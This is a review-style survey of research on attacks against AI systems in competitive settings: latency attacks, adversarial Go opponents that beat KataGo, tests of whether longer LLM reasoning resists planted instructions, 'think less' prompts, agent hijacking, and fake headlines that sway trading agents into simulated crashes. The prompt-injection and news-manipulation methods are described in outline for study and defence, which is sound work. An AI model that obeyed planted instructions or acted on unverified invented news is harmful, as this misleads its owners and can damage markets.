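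A fixed running time can be a serious disadvantage in a speed race. Suppose an early-exit network takes 50 ms on the 90% of inputs that are easy and 200 ms on the rest, for an average of 65 ms. Without early exits, every input takes 200 ms, so the owner adds 150 ms to nine inputs in ten to guard against attacks that may never happen. This makes sense if the deadline is 250 ms and acting earlier brings no reward. If the first to act wins, the defence may do the owner more harm than the attack would.

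Gu and colleagues found no defence that researchers had shown to contain an attack across a system with several different stages. Each defence they found protects only one stage, so an attacker may be able to stay under every stage's limit and still make the whole system too slow.

### Attacking a rival in a live contest

None of these experiments put the attacker and the target in the same contest. SlowTrack comes closest to measuring consequences, since its simulated car drove while under attack, but the car had no opponent to benefit from the delay. It is therefore unproven whether an attacker can win a contest by using a latency attack.

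The attacker might not have enough time to prepare an input. The strongest attack on spiking networks needs about four minutes of computing for a single input, which is too long if the opportunity lasts a second. Inputs prepared in advance and reused avoid this problem. Engorgio, an attack on language models, takes under three minutes to prepare a prompt that works repeatedly. But to prepare in advance, the attacker needs a good idea of which model the rival runs, because attacks weakened or failed on a different model in both the translation and the YOLO experiments.

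Slowing a rival does not always help the attacker win. A convoluted public announcement slows every trading agent that reads it, so a third firm whose program ignores the text may profit instead. The rival may also stop reading that source after its first loss.

A slowdown does not have to be large to affect the outcome. In Kang and colleagues' Street Fighter matches, a model that took 1.6 times as long to respond as its rival usually lost, although the rival did nothing to slow it. Most of the attacks above slow at least the step they target by more than that factor.

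## Experiments on misleading a system with hostile inputs

Speed doesn't protect a system from attacks meant to mislead it. Whether speed makes the system easier to mislead depends on what the system would do with more time. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that attack the same system repeatedly and change only how long it searches or reasons before acting. Every target below is a learned model or contains one.

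### Opponents trained against one system

An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to beat one particular system rather than to play well in general. It can't alter the target's code or sensor readings, so it has to mislead the target through its own moves. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained such opponents for simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner wins by crossing a line and a blocker wins by stopping it. The runner had practised for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers kept it fixed and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million.

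The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner responded with poor moves. When the researchers replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a constant value, the runner won 99% of games against the same blocker. The attack therefore worked through what the runner observed. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so an unfamiliar opponent was not enough to cause the failure.

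Further training protected the runner against this blocker, but the same attack method then produced a new blocker that beat the runner by physically getting in its way. The experiment didn't vary the runner's computing time, so it can't show whether a runner that took longer to compute each move would have coped better.

### Giving a Go program more time

Experiments on the board game Go varied the target program's computing time. Players place stones and capture the opponent's by surrounding them. KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, uses a neural network to judge positions and searches possible continuations, so its owner can set how much it searches before each move.

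In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early versions and moving to stronger ones that searched more. The opponent could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. Their first opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack, and the opponent lost all 1,000 test games.

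A second opponent found a weakness that was harder to remove. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Training this opponent took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The table shows its results against KataGo without the passing rule.

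| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search made KataGo harder to beat but much slower. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. At the same pace, searching 4,096 positions takes about 1.5 seconds, and KataGo already plays better than the best humans at that setting. The last two rows differ by only five games, which could be due to chance.

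The opponent searched only 600 positions per move, and searching more didn't help. It had already done the slow computation during training, so it could play much faster than KataGo and still win. It also lost to human amateurs, which confirms that it was exploiting a particular weakness. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from its games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program online.

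### Defences that worked until the attacker adapted

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with these rings. The updated program defended well against the original opponent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new opponents against each. The second defence was nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design first used for image recognition.

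| Defence | Positions searched per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training, last opponent in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training, separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
| Same defence and same opponent as the row above | 4,096 | 4% |
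| Different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

In the fourth and fifth rows, eight times as much search turned a likely loss for the defended KataGo into an almost certain win. At the pace above, the extra search raised the time per move from about 0.2 to 1.5 seconds, so an owner who chose the faster setting to save a second would have made this attack effective. But in the third row, a different opponent beat the same program fairly often even when KataGo searched 16 times the larger of those amounts, so extra time protected it only against attacks that its search could expose.

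Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, but the defence didn't work against slightly different rings, which human players handle easily. They also cite a concurrent study of a network that combined both designs, which coped better with ring positions but remained vulnerable. In a continuing contest, the defender's safety would therefore depend partly on how quickly it could retrain after each new attack, which is a much slower loop than choosing a move.

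### When longer reasoning helps

A language model can also spend more or less time on a decision. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to mislead. They attacked two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore everything between two markers. The attacker controlled the text between the markers and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

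For a given amount of effort by the attacker, the attacker's success rate usually fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The same happened when the attacker planted instructions on a web page that the model was reading. These tasks had clear rules, so the model could in principle work out that it should disregard the attacker's text. Longer reasoning didn't help when the rules were ambiguous. For example, when attackers reworded a request for harmful information so that it no longer clearly broke any rule, they succeeded about as often however long the model reasoned.

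Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning levels it was using. They needed 11 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between each took about 16, so increasing reasoning from one of these levels to the next gave no measurable protection. Each figure is an average over only 20 successful prompts.

A little reasoning can make a model more vulnerable to attack than none. When the attacker tried to make models give seven times the correct answer, the attack succeeded more often as the models' reasoning increased, then less often as it increased further. Zaremba and colleagues think models doing little reasoning lacked the computation to follow the attacker's instructions.

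### Making a model think too little or waste its thinking

Because these models set their own reasoning time, an attacker can try to change it. Zaremba and colleagues describe a "think less" attack, a prompt that makes the model easier to mislead by shortening its reasoning. It worked well on o1-mini but much less well on the larger o1-preview. Unlike a latency attack, which slows the victim's responses, this attack speeds them up. A monitor could flag unusually short reasoning, but an owner who measures only response time would see the faster responses as an improvement.

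The opposite failure, called "nerd sniping", occurs when a model gets stuck in unproductive reasoning. At all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. The long reasoning may not have caused the failures, because a confusing input could cause both. Either way, an owner can't treat a long response time as a sign of careful work.

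### Replications and contrary results

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the tests on 12 openly available models. They controlled how long each model reasoned by stopping it at a set number of tokens or making it continue until it reached that number. QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions in about 35% of cases with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. At 64 tokens a second, 100 tokens take less than two seconds, but 16,000 take more than four minutes, which is far too slow for many contests. As in OpenAI's tests, longer reasoning made little difference to how often the models refused harmful requests.

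Wu and colleagues also found that longer reasoning can do harm. They checked whether the reasoning contained the attacker's content, regardless of the final answer. By this measure, one model's robustness fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If each token carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful step, the chance of at least one is 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. This matters most for agents that can use tools while they reason. A trading agent that could send orders before it finished reasoning might make a bad trade even if it later reached the right conclusion.

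Extra reasoning also gives little protection against manipulated images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that in OpenAI's own tests, the largest amount of reasoning shown reduced attack success only from 46% to 39%. They propose that reasoning helps only if the model can already interpret the attacked input reasonably well. One model they tested gained little from extra computation until they trained its image-processing component to withstand such attacks, and much more afterward. The explanation also fits KataGo, whose search relies on a network that misjudges the rings, although they didn't test this.

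Results on newer models are mixed. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) used a trained attacker to plant instructions in material that an AI agent would read. Against GPT-5.6-Terra, a single attempt succeeded 19.4% of the time at low reasoning effort and 17.6% at high effort. With ten attempts, the figures were 48.4% and 43.6%. The attacker was the same at each setting, so an attacker trained specifically against high effort might have succeeded more often there.

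*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) tested two kinds of attack on the model Qwen-Flash and found that switching reasoning on raised the attacks' success rate in seven of eight comparisons. In banking tasks, one attack's success rate rose from 33% to 66%. The paper suggests that reasoning made the model better at carrying out the attacker's complicated instructions but not at recognising them. Zaremba and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the initial rise in their arithmetic tests. A developer therefore can't assume that a slower setting is safer without testing it on the relevant model and attacks.

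### Jammers and radios

In radio communication, speed and deception are hard to separate. A reactive jammer listens for a transmission, tunes to its channel and sends noise. The transmitting radio tries to switch channels before the noise arrives.

Suppose the radio stays on each channel for 10 ms and the jammer needs 4 ms to detect it, choose a response and start transmitting. The jammer can then disrupt the last 6 ms, or 60%, of each transmission. If the radio changes channel every 4 ms, the jamming always starts too late. But if the radio's learned model needs 6 ms to choose a channel, the radio can't change every 4 ms unless it plans several changes ahead, and those plans can't take account of what the jammer has just done.

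A slow jammer can still block a transmitter by predicting its next channel and waiting there. Grekhov, Kharchenko and Kondratiuk (2026), in *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication*, trained a drone's transmitter against a jammer that counted how often the transmitter moved from each channel to each other channel and used those counts to guess the next move. With 16 channels available, the transmitter learned to choose among them at random with equal probability. A jammer that can cover one channel at a time then guesses correctly about 6% of the time (1 in 16), however fast it computes.

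Random choice also takes almost no computation. If the radio and its receiver share a secret random list of channels, neither needs a learned model during the contest. Against this jammer, the fast and simple strategy was also the hardest to exploit, so more deliberation isn't always safer. Learning may be more useful against a jammer with a weakness. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, studied a jammer that changes its channels and the signal strength at which it reacts. Their radio learned to adjust its channel, its power and how it encoded data, and it kept data rates high as the jammer changed.

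The abstracts of both papers describe learning results but no trials with real radios, so the safest assumption is that the results come from simulations. Real radios take time to retune and may miss a weak signal, and either problem could decide which side wins.

### Altered and invented headlines

A trading agent that reads the news lets outsiders influence its decisions. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, altered headlines in ways that human readers wouldn't notice, by replacing letters with near-identical characters from other alphabets and adding invisible text. The trading system they attacked combined a forecast from past prices with a language model's rating of the news as good or bad. In the worst result among the nine language models they tried, altering a single day's headlines cut the system's annual return by 17.7 percentage points.

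A program could convert unusual characters and delete hidden text before the model reads a headline. This would take very little time, so competitors would gain almost no speed by removing the step. False statements in ordinary sentences are much harder to screen out.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested planted instructions and invented news on an AI agent making about 10,000 trading decisions on 15 US stocks. Planted instructions, such as telling the agent to ignore its orders, changed 14% of decisions. Invented news changed 62%, and two 30-word reports changed the decision on every stock. The agent reacted strongly to signs of credibility. Removing a named source or a word such as "BREAKING" from one report cut its success rate from 100% to 0%, although the claim was the same.

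These rates count any change in the action or the number of shares, so they don't measure lost profit. A sensible agent should also react to real news of an arrest or a fraud, and it can't tell from the text alone whether the report is true. A model can reason from its instructions that it should ignore a marked passage, but it has to consult another source to discover that a reported arrest never happened. Wang and Saxena's results fit this explanation. GPT-4o, a larger model than the GPT-4o-mini in their main agent, resisted some types of attack completely, but invented facts still changed 93% of its decisions. GPT-5, a reasoning model, did no better against invented facts.

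The design of the agent made more difference. The attack still succeeded 74% of the time when several agents debated as equals, but only 9% of the time when they reported to a central agent. However, a group that rarely reacts to false news may also react too rarely to true news. Wang and Saxena argue that researchers should compare defences at a fixed rate of false alarms.

The paper's main agent made a single call to a small model because, according to the paper, designs with many calls can take minutes per decision, by which time the news has lost its value. The extra steps might catch a false report, but they also cause the delay that makes the safer design unattractive. If many firms chose the faster design, one false headline could move a whole market.

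### The price of skipping a check

Researchers have measured how more search or reasoning changes the success of particular attacks on particular systems. The claim that competition will push owners to give up this protection is inferred from the incentives in a speed race. The effect of using a smaller model is also partly inferred. The smaller model did worse against the "think less" attack and some false news, but the models compared differ in more than size. None of these experiments attacked both a model and a compressed copy of it, which would isolate the effect of compression.

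The tests on Go, reasoning and invented news also didn't penalise the target for taking longer. An illustrative calculation shows how such a penalty changes the choice. Suppose a trading agent earns $3 if it acts at once on a true headline, but only $1 if it first checks another source, because the price has moved. Acting at once on a false headline loses $20, whereas a check avoids the trade. If a share q of the headlines are false, acting at once is better when:

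3(1 − q) − 20q > 1(1 − q)

This holds if q is below 1/11, or about 9%. In a race where a late order earns nothing, the limit rises to 3/23, or about 13%, so the owner would tolerate more false headlines before adding the check.

The owner can estimate q from past news, but a rival who profits from the agent's mistakes can raise q by publishing more false reports. If the agent skips the check because false headlines have been rare, rivals have a reason to publish more of them.

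## Simulated markets of AI traders

An agent that believes a false headline loses its owner's money, but whether the whole market falls depends on how many other agents sell at the same time and who is willing to buy. Wang and Saxena (2026) tested this in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* by measuring how three language models trade, then putting hundreds of agents that copy those decisions into an artificial market.

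### How the three models trade

The models were GPT-5.6-luna, DeepSeek-v4-flash and Gemini-3.5-flash, called Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini below. Each received 108 market descriptions three times and answered each one with an order to buy, sell or hold. Each description gave recent prices and a holding of 300 shares, which the agent had either just bought or held at a 3% loss. Half of the descriptions also included an unsourced headline that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

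When the headline was present, DeepSeek and Gemini always sold, and Luna sold 77% of the time. Nearly every sale covered the whole holding. Without a headline, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold after large falls if its holding was already losing money, and it did so in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% in five minutes. Gemini often bought after a fall if its holding was new, but sometimes sold if the holding was losing money. All three models could therefore start a crash by selling on news, but only DeepSeek and Gemini could deepen one by selling as prices fell.

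Wang and Saxena also replayed hoaxes that had moved real share prices. All three models sold everything in response to a fake press release copied from one that erased $2.2 billion of the company Emulex's market value within 16 minutes in 2000. But Luna held in 318 of 324 decisions on a 2013 tweet from a hacked Associated Press account and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. It usually replied that the item needed confirmation.

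Gemini sold on the 2013 tweet in 28% of cases when the text named Barack Obama, and most of the replies in which it didn't sell mentioned the hack or called the item a hoax. When the text said "the President" instead, Gemini sold in 96% of cases. It had apparently recalled the event rather than assessing the claim, and recall would not protect it from a new hoax.

### The price rule and the shocks

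The simulated market trades one share, with a constant true value of $100, for one hour. Every second, the price changes by:

λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + a small random amount

Here λ is the price impact of one share, which is $0.0004 in a calm market and up to five times that after a volatile minute, because buyers tend to withdraw when prices swing. A sale of 300 shares therefore lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market and by as much as 60 cents in a volatile one. Value traders take the other side, buying 80 shares per second for every dollar the price is below $100 and selling at the same rate for every dollar it is above.

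Each agent holds 300 shares and decides once every 240 seconds, at a different moment from the others. Wang and Saxena chose this interval because TradingAgents, a widely used open-source design, needed at least that long to make one decision. The agents buy or sell with the probabilities measured in the first stage, without calling a language model.

One of three shocks arrives after ten minutes. The first is the fake headline, which reaches about 14 in 15 agents. With no agents present, it lowers the price by only 0.1%. The second is a sell program, in which someone sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes. The third is an "outside crash", in which someone sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, enough to cause a fall about as large as the one in 2010.

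The price rule gives a simple estimate of how far steady selling should push the price. If someone sells S shares per second, the price falls until the value traders buy S shares per second, which happens at S/80 dollars below $100.

| Who sells | Shares | Period | Shares per second | Estimated fall | Fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell program, no agents | 120,000 | 600 s | 200 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
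| Outside crash, no agents | 220,000 | 300 s | 733 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents after the headline | 112,000 | 240 s | 467 | 5.8% | 9.6% |

The estimate works well for the first two rows but not for the agents. They sell in blocks of 300 shares at irregular times, so several blocks can arrive within a few seconds, when volatility has already raised the price impact. This bunching probably explains most of the extra fall.

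### Why the headline causes a crash

Wang and Saxena counted a fall of at least 5% within the hour as a flash crash. They ran each setting 50 times. A flash crash followed the fake headline in one run (2%) with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% of runs with 150, 92% with 200 and all runs with 300. The rates for the other two models were within eight percentage points of these. The jump between 100 and 200 agents is partly due to the 5% cut-off, because doubling the number of sellers roughly doubles the fall, which brings it above 5% in most runs.

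With 400 agents, the investors ended up 5.2% worse off than if they had held their shares. An attacker who had borrowed and sold shares before posting the headline could buy them back at a lower price without hacking any agents.

These agents are very slow by the standards of automated trading. In one run with 400 agents, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes after the headline because no order based on it had reached the market. A person could have read the headline and placed an order through a broker in that time. The price then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes as the value traders bought. The crash happened because hundreds of agents made the same decision and their orders all arrived within one 240-second cycle.

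Several of the robustness checks support this explanation. 200 agents never caused a crash and 400 always did, both when the headline reached only half of the agents and when each agent split its sale into four smaller orders over one cycle. Giving each agent its own cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds, which spread the orders over a longer period, was the most effective change. It reduced the crash rate with 400 agents from 100% to 13%, although 600 agents still caused a crash in 97% of runs.

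### What slowing the market would change

Remedies for a speed race would do little to prevent this crash. If the exchange held a batch auction every tenth of a second, the agents' orders, which arrive over 240 seconds, would be spread across 2,400 auctions. About 373 of the 400 agents see the headline and sell, or one sale for every six or seven auctions, so an auction would seldom combine even two sales. A speed bump that delayed every order by the same few milliseconds would produce the same crash a few milliseconds later.

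Slowing the agents by many minutes could help if it also spread out their orders. By the S/80 estimate, the same sales spread over 40 minutes would lower the price by only about 0.6%. But an owner who wants to sell before everyone else has no reason to accept such a delay.

Speed matters a great deal when agents react to falling prices. DeepSeek agents reacted this way without any attacker. With 300 of them in the market, the sell program caused a flash crash in 94% of runs. With 400, the outside crash deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. Wang and Saxena then made these agents decide more often.

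| 400 DeepSeek agents decide every | Deepest fall, sell program | Deepest fall, outside crash |
|---|---|---|
| 240 s | 6.6% | 17.3% |
| 120 s | 13.6% | 24.6% |
| 60 s | 24.2% | 35.9% |
| No agents present | 2.6% | 9.2% |

At 240 seconds, many of the agents' sales arrive when the outside selling is nearly over. Faster agents sell while it is still going on, and they see the effect of one another's sales sooner. The value traders don't get faster, so only the destabilising part of the loop speeds up, which is the dangerous case in Richardson's equations. Doubling the demand from value traders helped. With that change, 400 agents and the outside crash together lowered the price by 8.6%.

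### Pauses, freezes and loss limits

Wang and Saxena tested several controls on the same shocks, including Limit Up-Limit Down, the pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks. In the simulated version, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and trading stops for five minutes if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds.

The other controls apply to the agents. A freeze blocks their new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp price fall within one minute, without waiting for a model to respond. A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position and caps its holding at 300 shares. A source check lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

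| Control, with 400 DeepSeek agents | Fall after fake headline | Fall after sell program | Fall in outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No agents present | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

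The exchange never paused trading in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price and lowered the 5% limit. A rule that compares the price with a recent average can miss a crash that takes several minutes. In the outside crash, which was steeper, trading paused about twice per run and the fall was smaller.

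The freeze worked against all three shocks because it responds to a much smaller fall. Its trigger is three times the normal variation in a calm minute, or roughly 20 cents given the simulation's random price changes. Two agents' sales would cause about that large a fall in a calm market, so the freeze starts before nearly all the other sales happen.

A trigger this sensitive also causes false alarms. In an hour with no shock, the freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Loosening the trigger to five times the normal variation reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. Combined with the loss limit, the looser trigger still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

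To test whether halting agents traps investors when bad news is true, Wang and Saxena lowered the share's true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and investors who sold near the bottom did worse than those who held. With the freeze and loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

The loss limit works only because it stops the agent from trading. The more familiar stop-loss order instead sells the holding when the price reaches a set level. With stop-losses at the same 3% threshold, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half, because each wave of sales pushed other agents past their own thresholds. The stop-loss orders bypassed the freeze, so it didn't prevent this. Owners who add stop-losses for protection may therefore make the market much less stable if many of them do so.

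Source checks depend on an independent second source. If the check failed for half of 400 agents, perhaps because another outlet had copied the false report, the headline still caused a crash in 88% of runs. Adding the freeze and the loss limit removed those crashes. The freeze is the only part of these agents that has to act quickly, so a speed limit on the whole market could be counterproductive if it also delayed the freeze.

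### Similar models and mixed ones

Using models from different companies did not protect the market from the headline. A population divided equally among Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini crashed the market in 92% of runs with 200 agents and all runs with 400, because all three models sell on such news. Mixing the models reduced the outside crash from 17.3% to 12.8% with 400 agents, because Luna doesn't react to prices alone. Stability depends on how similar the agents' decisions are in a particular situation, and the number of companies supplying the models is a poor guide to that.

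Giving the agents different personalities prevented some crashes but caused others. Wang and Saxena instructed them to act as five types of investor, including a long-term saver, a retiree and a "momentum" trader who follows recent price changes. Since some of these types held their shares after the headline, 200 DeepSeek agents caused a crash in only 4% of runs, though 400 still caused one every time. But the momentum instructions led Luna agents to sell on price changes alone, which they had never done before, and 400 Luna agents given the mix of personalities turned the sell program into a crash every time.

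According to The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading*, Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen of New York University examined nearly one million institutional fund holdings. They found that portfolios had grown more similar as AI use spread, especially among firms that used it more. This is a correlation, and funds can hold the same shares without selling them in the same four minutes. The findings are consistent with the danger in the simulation but don't show that it exists in real markets.

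### Withdrawals from a fund

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, studies a game in which AI investors in a mutual fund choose whether to redeem their shares early or stay until the fund's investment matures. Speed plays no part in the game. Each early redemption makes staying less attractive for the others. If the investment's prospects are poor, everyone should redeem early, and if they are good, everyone should stay. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do, so a run and no run are both possible.

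One group of investors used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates what each action is worth and updates the estimate after every payoff. When there was no risk that the investment would default and pay nothing, these investors learned to leave if prospects were below a certain level and stay if they were above it. When there was such a risk, they all left, even when prospects were good and staying would have paid more on average.

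Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after someone who gets burned once and then avoids every stove. Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 1.5 four times in five and nothing when there is a default, for an average of 1.2. Suppose also that a learner starts with the correct estimate of 1.2 for staying and moves it halfway towards each new payoff. A single default reduces the estimate to 0.6, so the learner now redeems. It then rarely tries staying, so it has few chances to correct the mistake. In the fund, its withdrawal also lowers the payoff for those who stay, which pushes them towards the same mistake.

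The language models in the experiment reasoned about each decision instead of learning from repeated payoffs, and the risk of default hardly affected them. But when the fund's prospects were middling, copies with the same instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, so some left and some stayed. When each copy received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, the copies agreed more closely and mostly followed the cut-off that economic theory predicts.

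This result seems to conflict with the headline crash, where nearly all copies of one model did the same thing. The results probably differ because news of an investigation clearly suggests selling, whereas the fund game has two defensible answers when prospects are middling. Agents that share a model therefore act together only if the model interprets their input the same way each time.

The two kinds of investor may need different remedies. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a summary of the research, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers, which pause trading, could help curb excessive withdrawals. A pause would give people time to intervene, but it wouldn't change a Q-learner's low estimate of the value of staying, so the run could resume afterwards. Better information might help language models agree, though agreement is dangerous if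 the information is false.

### Speculators who create the trend

AI speculators could create a price movement on purpose. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, models a market with trend-followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited means to do so. In this market, a few informed speculators can create a bubble by trading heavily in the same direction, then sell together at a profit.

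The speculators' profit comes from the trend-followers, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each share bought or sold moves the price by a tenth of a cent. The speculators buy 1,000 shares at an average of $100.50, which takes the price from $100 to $101. Trend-followers see the rise and buy 2,000 shares, taking the price to $103. The speculators then sell their 1,000 shares at an average of $102.50 and make $2,000. As the price falls, the trend-followers sell their shares too, which returns the price to $100. They paid an average of $102 per share and receive $101, so they lose the $2,000 that the speculators made.

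A program that judged each trade by its immediate payoff would have little reason to make the speculators' first purchase, which makes sense only if they foresee how the trend-followers will respond. Goldstein (2026) describes this as a move from "reactive" Q-learning to planning, in which the speculators learn to coordinate on price paths that benefit them. In earlier simulations by the same researchers, learning programs colluded by trading less aggressively against each other, which made prices less informative.

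These simulations use learning algorithms and don't show that current language models would find such a strategy. But DeepSeek tends to sell after a fall once its holding is losing money, which is partly how a trend-follower behaves. An attacker who knew this could try to profit by pushing the price down, without a false headline. A source check would not help, because the falling price would be real. The freeze might help, since it responds to the fall itself, but speculators could try to move the price slowly enough to avoid triggering it.

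### How many agents a real crash would need

The crash study's numbers apply to a thinly traded share, where selling $12 million of stock over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. Wang and Saxena repeated the main test in markets up to ten times deeper. The number of agents needed to cause a crash grew in proportion with market depth, so in a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the AI-agent accounts that the US broker Robinhood had reported by September 2026.

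A crash would be harder to cause than the comparison suggests. All 1,500 accounts would have to hold $30,000 each of the same share and sell within about four minutes of one another. If the same proportion applied in a market 100 times deeper than the original, a crash would need about 30,000 such accounts, a fifth of Robinhood's total. A small company's share is therefore a more plausible target than a large one's.

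The agents' fixed policies are another limitation, which Wang and Saxena partly tested. In 15 runs, they had the real Luna model make each decision during the ten minutes after the headline, using prices that the agents' own sales had already moved, and the crash rates matched those of the copies. The reactions to falling prices are less certain, because each measured probability comes from only nine answers. When they resampled those answers, the sell program caused crashes in anywhere from none to all of the runs with 800 Gemini agents. The agents also don't learn from a crash, whereas an owner who lost money in one would probably change the program.

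The crash study's largest gap is that it has no professional market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell. The value traders who replace them know that the share is worth $100 and never run out of money, so the price is certain to recover once the selling stops. Real market makers might buy faster than the value traders and prevent the crash, or they might leave and make it worse. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a threshold in its own model beyond which market making collapses. It also finds hysteresis, meaning that restoring the conditions from just before the collapse is not enough to bring the market makers back. Prices in such a market could stay low after the agents had finished selling, which can't happen in the crash study.

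## War games and expert argument on military speed

Nobody has observed a flash war. The case for expecting one rests on war games, an analogy with markets, and reasoning about what armed forces could gain from speed. Evidence on nuclear weapons is just as scarce. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, finds plausible arguments on both sides and no data to show which side is right. Most of these arguments concern learned systems that armed forces may use in future, whereas the automatic defences already in service are mostly rule-based.

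### Four premises

The flash-war argument holds only if four conditions are met in the same situation: machines act faster than people, rivals have to match each other's speed, opposing systems interact in ways nobody can predict, and people can't intervene in time.

The premise about machine speed is the least controversial. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, point out that a drone that selects its own targets doesn't have to wait for a radio link, which can take up to a few seconds, or for an operator to think, which can take minutes. But the premise fits simple defensive programs and small specialised models much better than it fits large language models, which acted more slowly than people in Tang and colleagues' games.

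Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, worried about the pressure to match a rival. He asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' "Terminators" made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, calls this a security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to protect itself makes others less safe and leads them to do the same. He denies that there is an arms race in spending, since AI research took about $5 billion of a US defence budget of more than $700 billion in 2020. But the "arms race in speed" he describes requires little spending, because removing a human approval step can cost almost nothing.

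The best objection is that acting first doesn't always win. Horowitz argues that a state confident in its second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, has little reason to accept unreliable automation. He expects states that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted. In the two-firm speed race, a secure second strike reduces the prize for being first. The objection is weaker for conventional forces. If a missile battery's crew expect it to be destroyed within a minute, they have a strong reason to fire at once.

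Speed can also frighten the side that has it, because fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker defeat as well as a quicker victory, as Horowitz warned according to *Risky Business*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative account of a seminar. A government that fears losing within hours might let local commanders decide on nuclear use, or plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. Horowitz's 2019 article "When Speed Kills" and GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, the summary of a talk based on the same work, both treat greater speed and reduced human control as separate characteristics of autonomous weapons. The distinction is useful because a state can speed up its sensors without giving up control of its weapons.

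Altmann and Sauer illustrate unpredictable interaction with two swarms of armed drones facing each other in a crisis. Each swarm has a split second to react to signs of an attack, and either might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. Neither side can test its software against the other's beforehand. Scharre adds that armed forces in a hurry may not even test their own systems properly. Schedule pressure led the US programme for the V-22 Osprey aircraft to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The Osprey has human pilots, so this is evidence about rushed testing, not about how AI systems interact.

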